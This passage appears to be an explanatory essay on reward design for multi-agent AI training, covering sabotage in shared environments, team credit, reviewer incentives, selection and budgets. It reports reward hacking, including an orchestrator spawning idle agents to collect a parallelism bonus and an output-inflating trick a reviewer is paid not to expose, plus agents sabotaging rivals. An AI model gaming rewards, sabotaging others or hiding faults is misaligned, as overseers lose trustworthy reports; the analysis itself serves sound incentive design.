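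If the attempts run separately, none of them can affect another's score, so sabotage gains nothing. Comparing them still removes the effect of the task's difficulty, which is a common shock. Collusion gains nothing either, because if every attempt does equally badly, all of them score zero and training reinforces none of them.

This changes if the attempts share an environment, such as a folder of files or a test server, because an agent can then raise its standing by lowering another's score. With two agents, the worked example gives sabotage of 0.25 and a surplus of 0.125, as in the first table.

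In a larger group, the danger of sabotage depends on how many rivals one act can harm. Suppose ten agents each receive their own output minus the group's average, without the division by $\sigma$. Taking a unit off one rival's output raises an agent's reward by only 0.1, so if each agent can harm only one other, sabotage falls to 0.025 and the surplus is 0.469. But if one act harms all nine rivals, as when an agent overloads a server they all use, the agent gains 0.9 for each unit that every rival loses. Each agent would then lose about 2 units to the others, and the surplus would be −1.6. AI agents are easier to keep apart than salespeople, and running attempts in separate copies of the environment removes the problem.

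Developers can use the same formula for teams by comparing whole team runs. In *Dr. MAS* and *DecArena* (2026), every decision in a run receives that run's score, so teammates have no reason to harm one another. Rival teams can't interfere with each other if their runs are separate. However, an idle agent in a good run gets the same credit as the agents that did the work. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) addresses this by comparing the result with what the group would have achieved without the agent's move, which amounts to a difference reward.

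### When the score is wrong

An undivided reward gives the agents the same goal, which is a drawback if the score measures the wrong thing. Suppose Lin finds a trick that adds 1 to the recorded output but produces nothing. She gains from using it under any of the rewards in the first table, but Zhao's incentive to expose her depends on the reward. He would gain by exposing her in a tournament, neither gain nor lose if he were rewarded for his own output, and lose 1 if the reward were undivided.

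A reviewer that shares the team's reward has the same problem. If it reports a fault that the score would have missed, its reward falls. This is an inference from the reward structure, not an observed result, but Zhang's survey describes related failures. When the checker and the model it checks come from the same family, both can drift in the same direction until the checker's approval is weak evidence of good work. In another case, a coordinating agent earned a bonus for running tasks in parallel and could collect it by starting agents that did nothing useful. The developer, Moonshot, added a reward for finishing the tasks and reduced both rewards to zero over the course of training.

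Giving the reviewer a separate reward restores its independence, but a bonus for every reported fault would encourage it to invent faults and so sabotage the worker's measured output. It would be better to reward the reviewer for correct verdicts, as judged by a check that neither agent controls. *Stronger-MAS* offers a partial example in which one agent writes code, another tests it, and the team's reward depends on a trusted set of tests. If the reward depended only on the second agent's tests, both agents would gain from easy ones.

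### When agents have different owners

A shared reward works only if someone can set it for every agent. Suppose Lin and Zhao belong to different companies, and each company cares only about its own agent's output minus that agent's costs. If both companies train their agents to help, each gets 0.625. If neither does, each gets 0.5. But if only Zhao's company stops its agent from helping, it gets 0.75 and Lin's company gets 0.375. So each company is tempted to train an unhelpful agent, even though both would do better if both agents helped.

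Repeated dealings can support cooperation between the companies, as they can between colleagues. Here, each company must give the next round a weight of at least 0.5 and be able to tell whether the other's agent is helping. Anthropic points out that people rely on reputation, courts and peer review to decide whom to trust, and that agents don't yet have equivalents.

A shared reward would also be wrong for some agents. If each seller in Anthropic's pricing game received the group's total profit, the sellers would have even more reason to keep prices high. Rewarding each seller for its own profit at least gives it a reason to undercut the others. A shared reward suits a group whose total output the public wants more of, and competing sellers may not be such a group.

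### Keeping only the winners

Developers also decide which versions of an agent to keep, and this can turn a cooperative reward back into a tournament. Suppose Lin and Zhao both learned from the undivided reward to put in effort of 1 and help of 0.25, and the developer then plans to keep whichever agent has the higher individual output. If a new version of Zhao stops helping, its chance of being kept rises from 50% to 62%. If it sabotages Lin by 0.25 instead of helping, its chance rises to 72%.

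Ranking teammates by the shared reward can be even worse. They all receive the same group score, so if only an agent's own costs are subtracted from its score, the one that did least always ranks first. The difference reward works better. With luck held fixed, the helpful version of Zhao scores 0.625 after costs and the unhelpful version scores 0.5.

A developer can also keep or discard whole teams. Under this rule, an agent that harms its teammates lowers its own chance of being kept, but an idle agent can be kept because its team is strong. Rival teams need separate environments for the same reason that rival attempts do.

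Selection can narrow a population quickly. In 8 of the 10 runs where the market simulated by Pilgrim and colleagues charged for each token, all the agents left at the end descended from a single original prompt. This didn't happen in any run where agents dropped out at random. The simulated agents couldn't harm one another, but where agents can, a harmful version that gained an advantage might take over just as quickly.

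A developer may not control this selection. Customers also choose which agents to keep using, and they may see only what each agent produced, not how much it helped the others.

### When agents can spend their rewards

A developer can give every agent a full copy of a score, but has to divide money and computing time among them. If ten agents are funded by equal shares of the revenue they bring in, each receives only a tenth of what it adds, and so again has a reason to free ride. Wolpert and Tumer note more generally that when agents trade money, one account can rise only if another falls, which suits some group goals and works against others.

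If agents split a fixed budget of computing time in proportion to their output, each gains when the others produce less, as the fruit pickers did under relative pay. Giving all the time to the best agent creates a winner-take-all tournament.

The developer can avoid both problems by keeping the budget separate from the reward. She can train the agents with the group's score as their reward and give computing time to whichever agent can add most to that score. An agent then has a reason to give up time that another could use better. This is harder when the agents run real businesses, because an agent that can't pay its bills has to stop, whatever reward its developer used in training.
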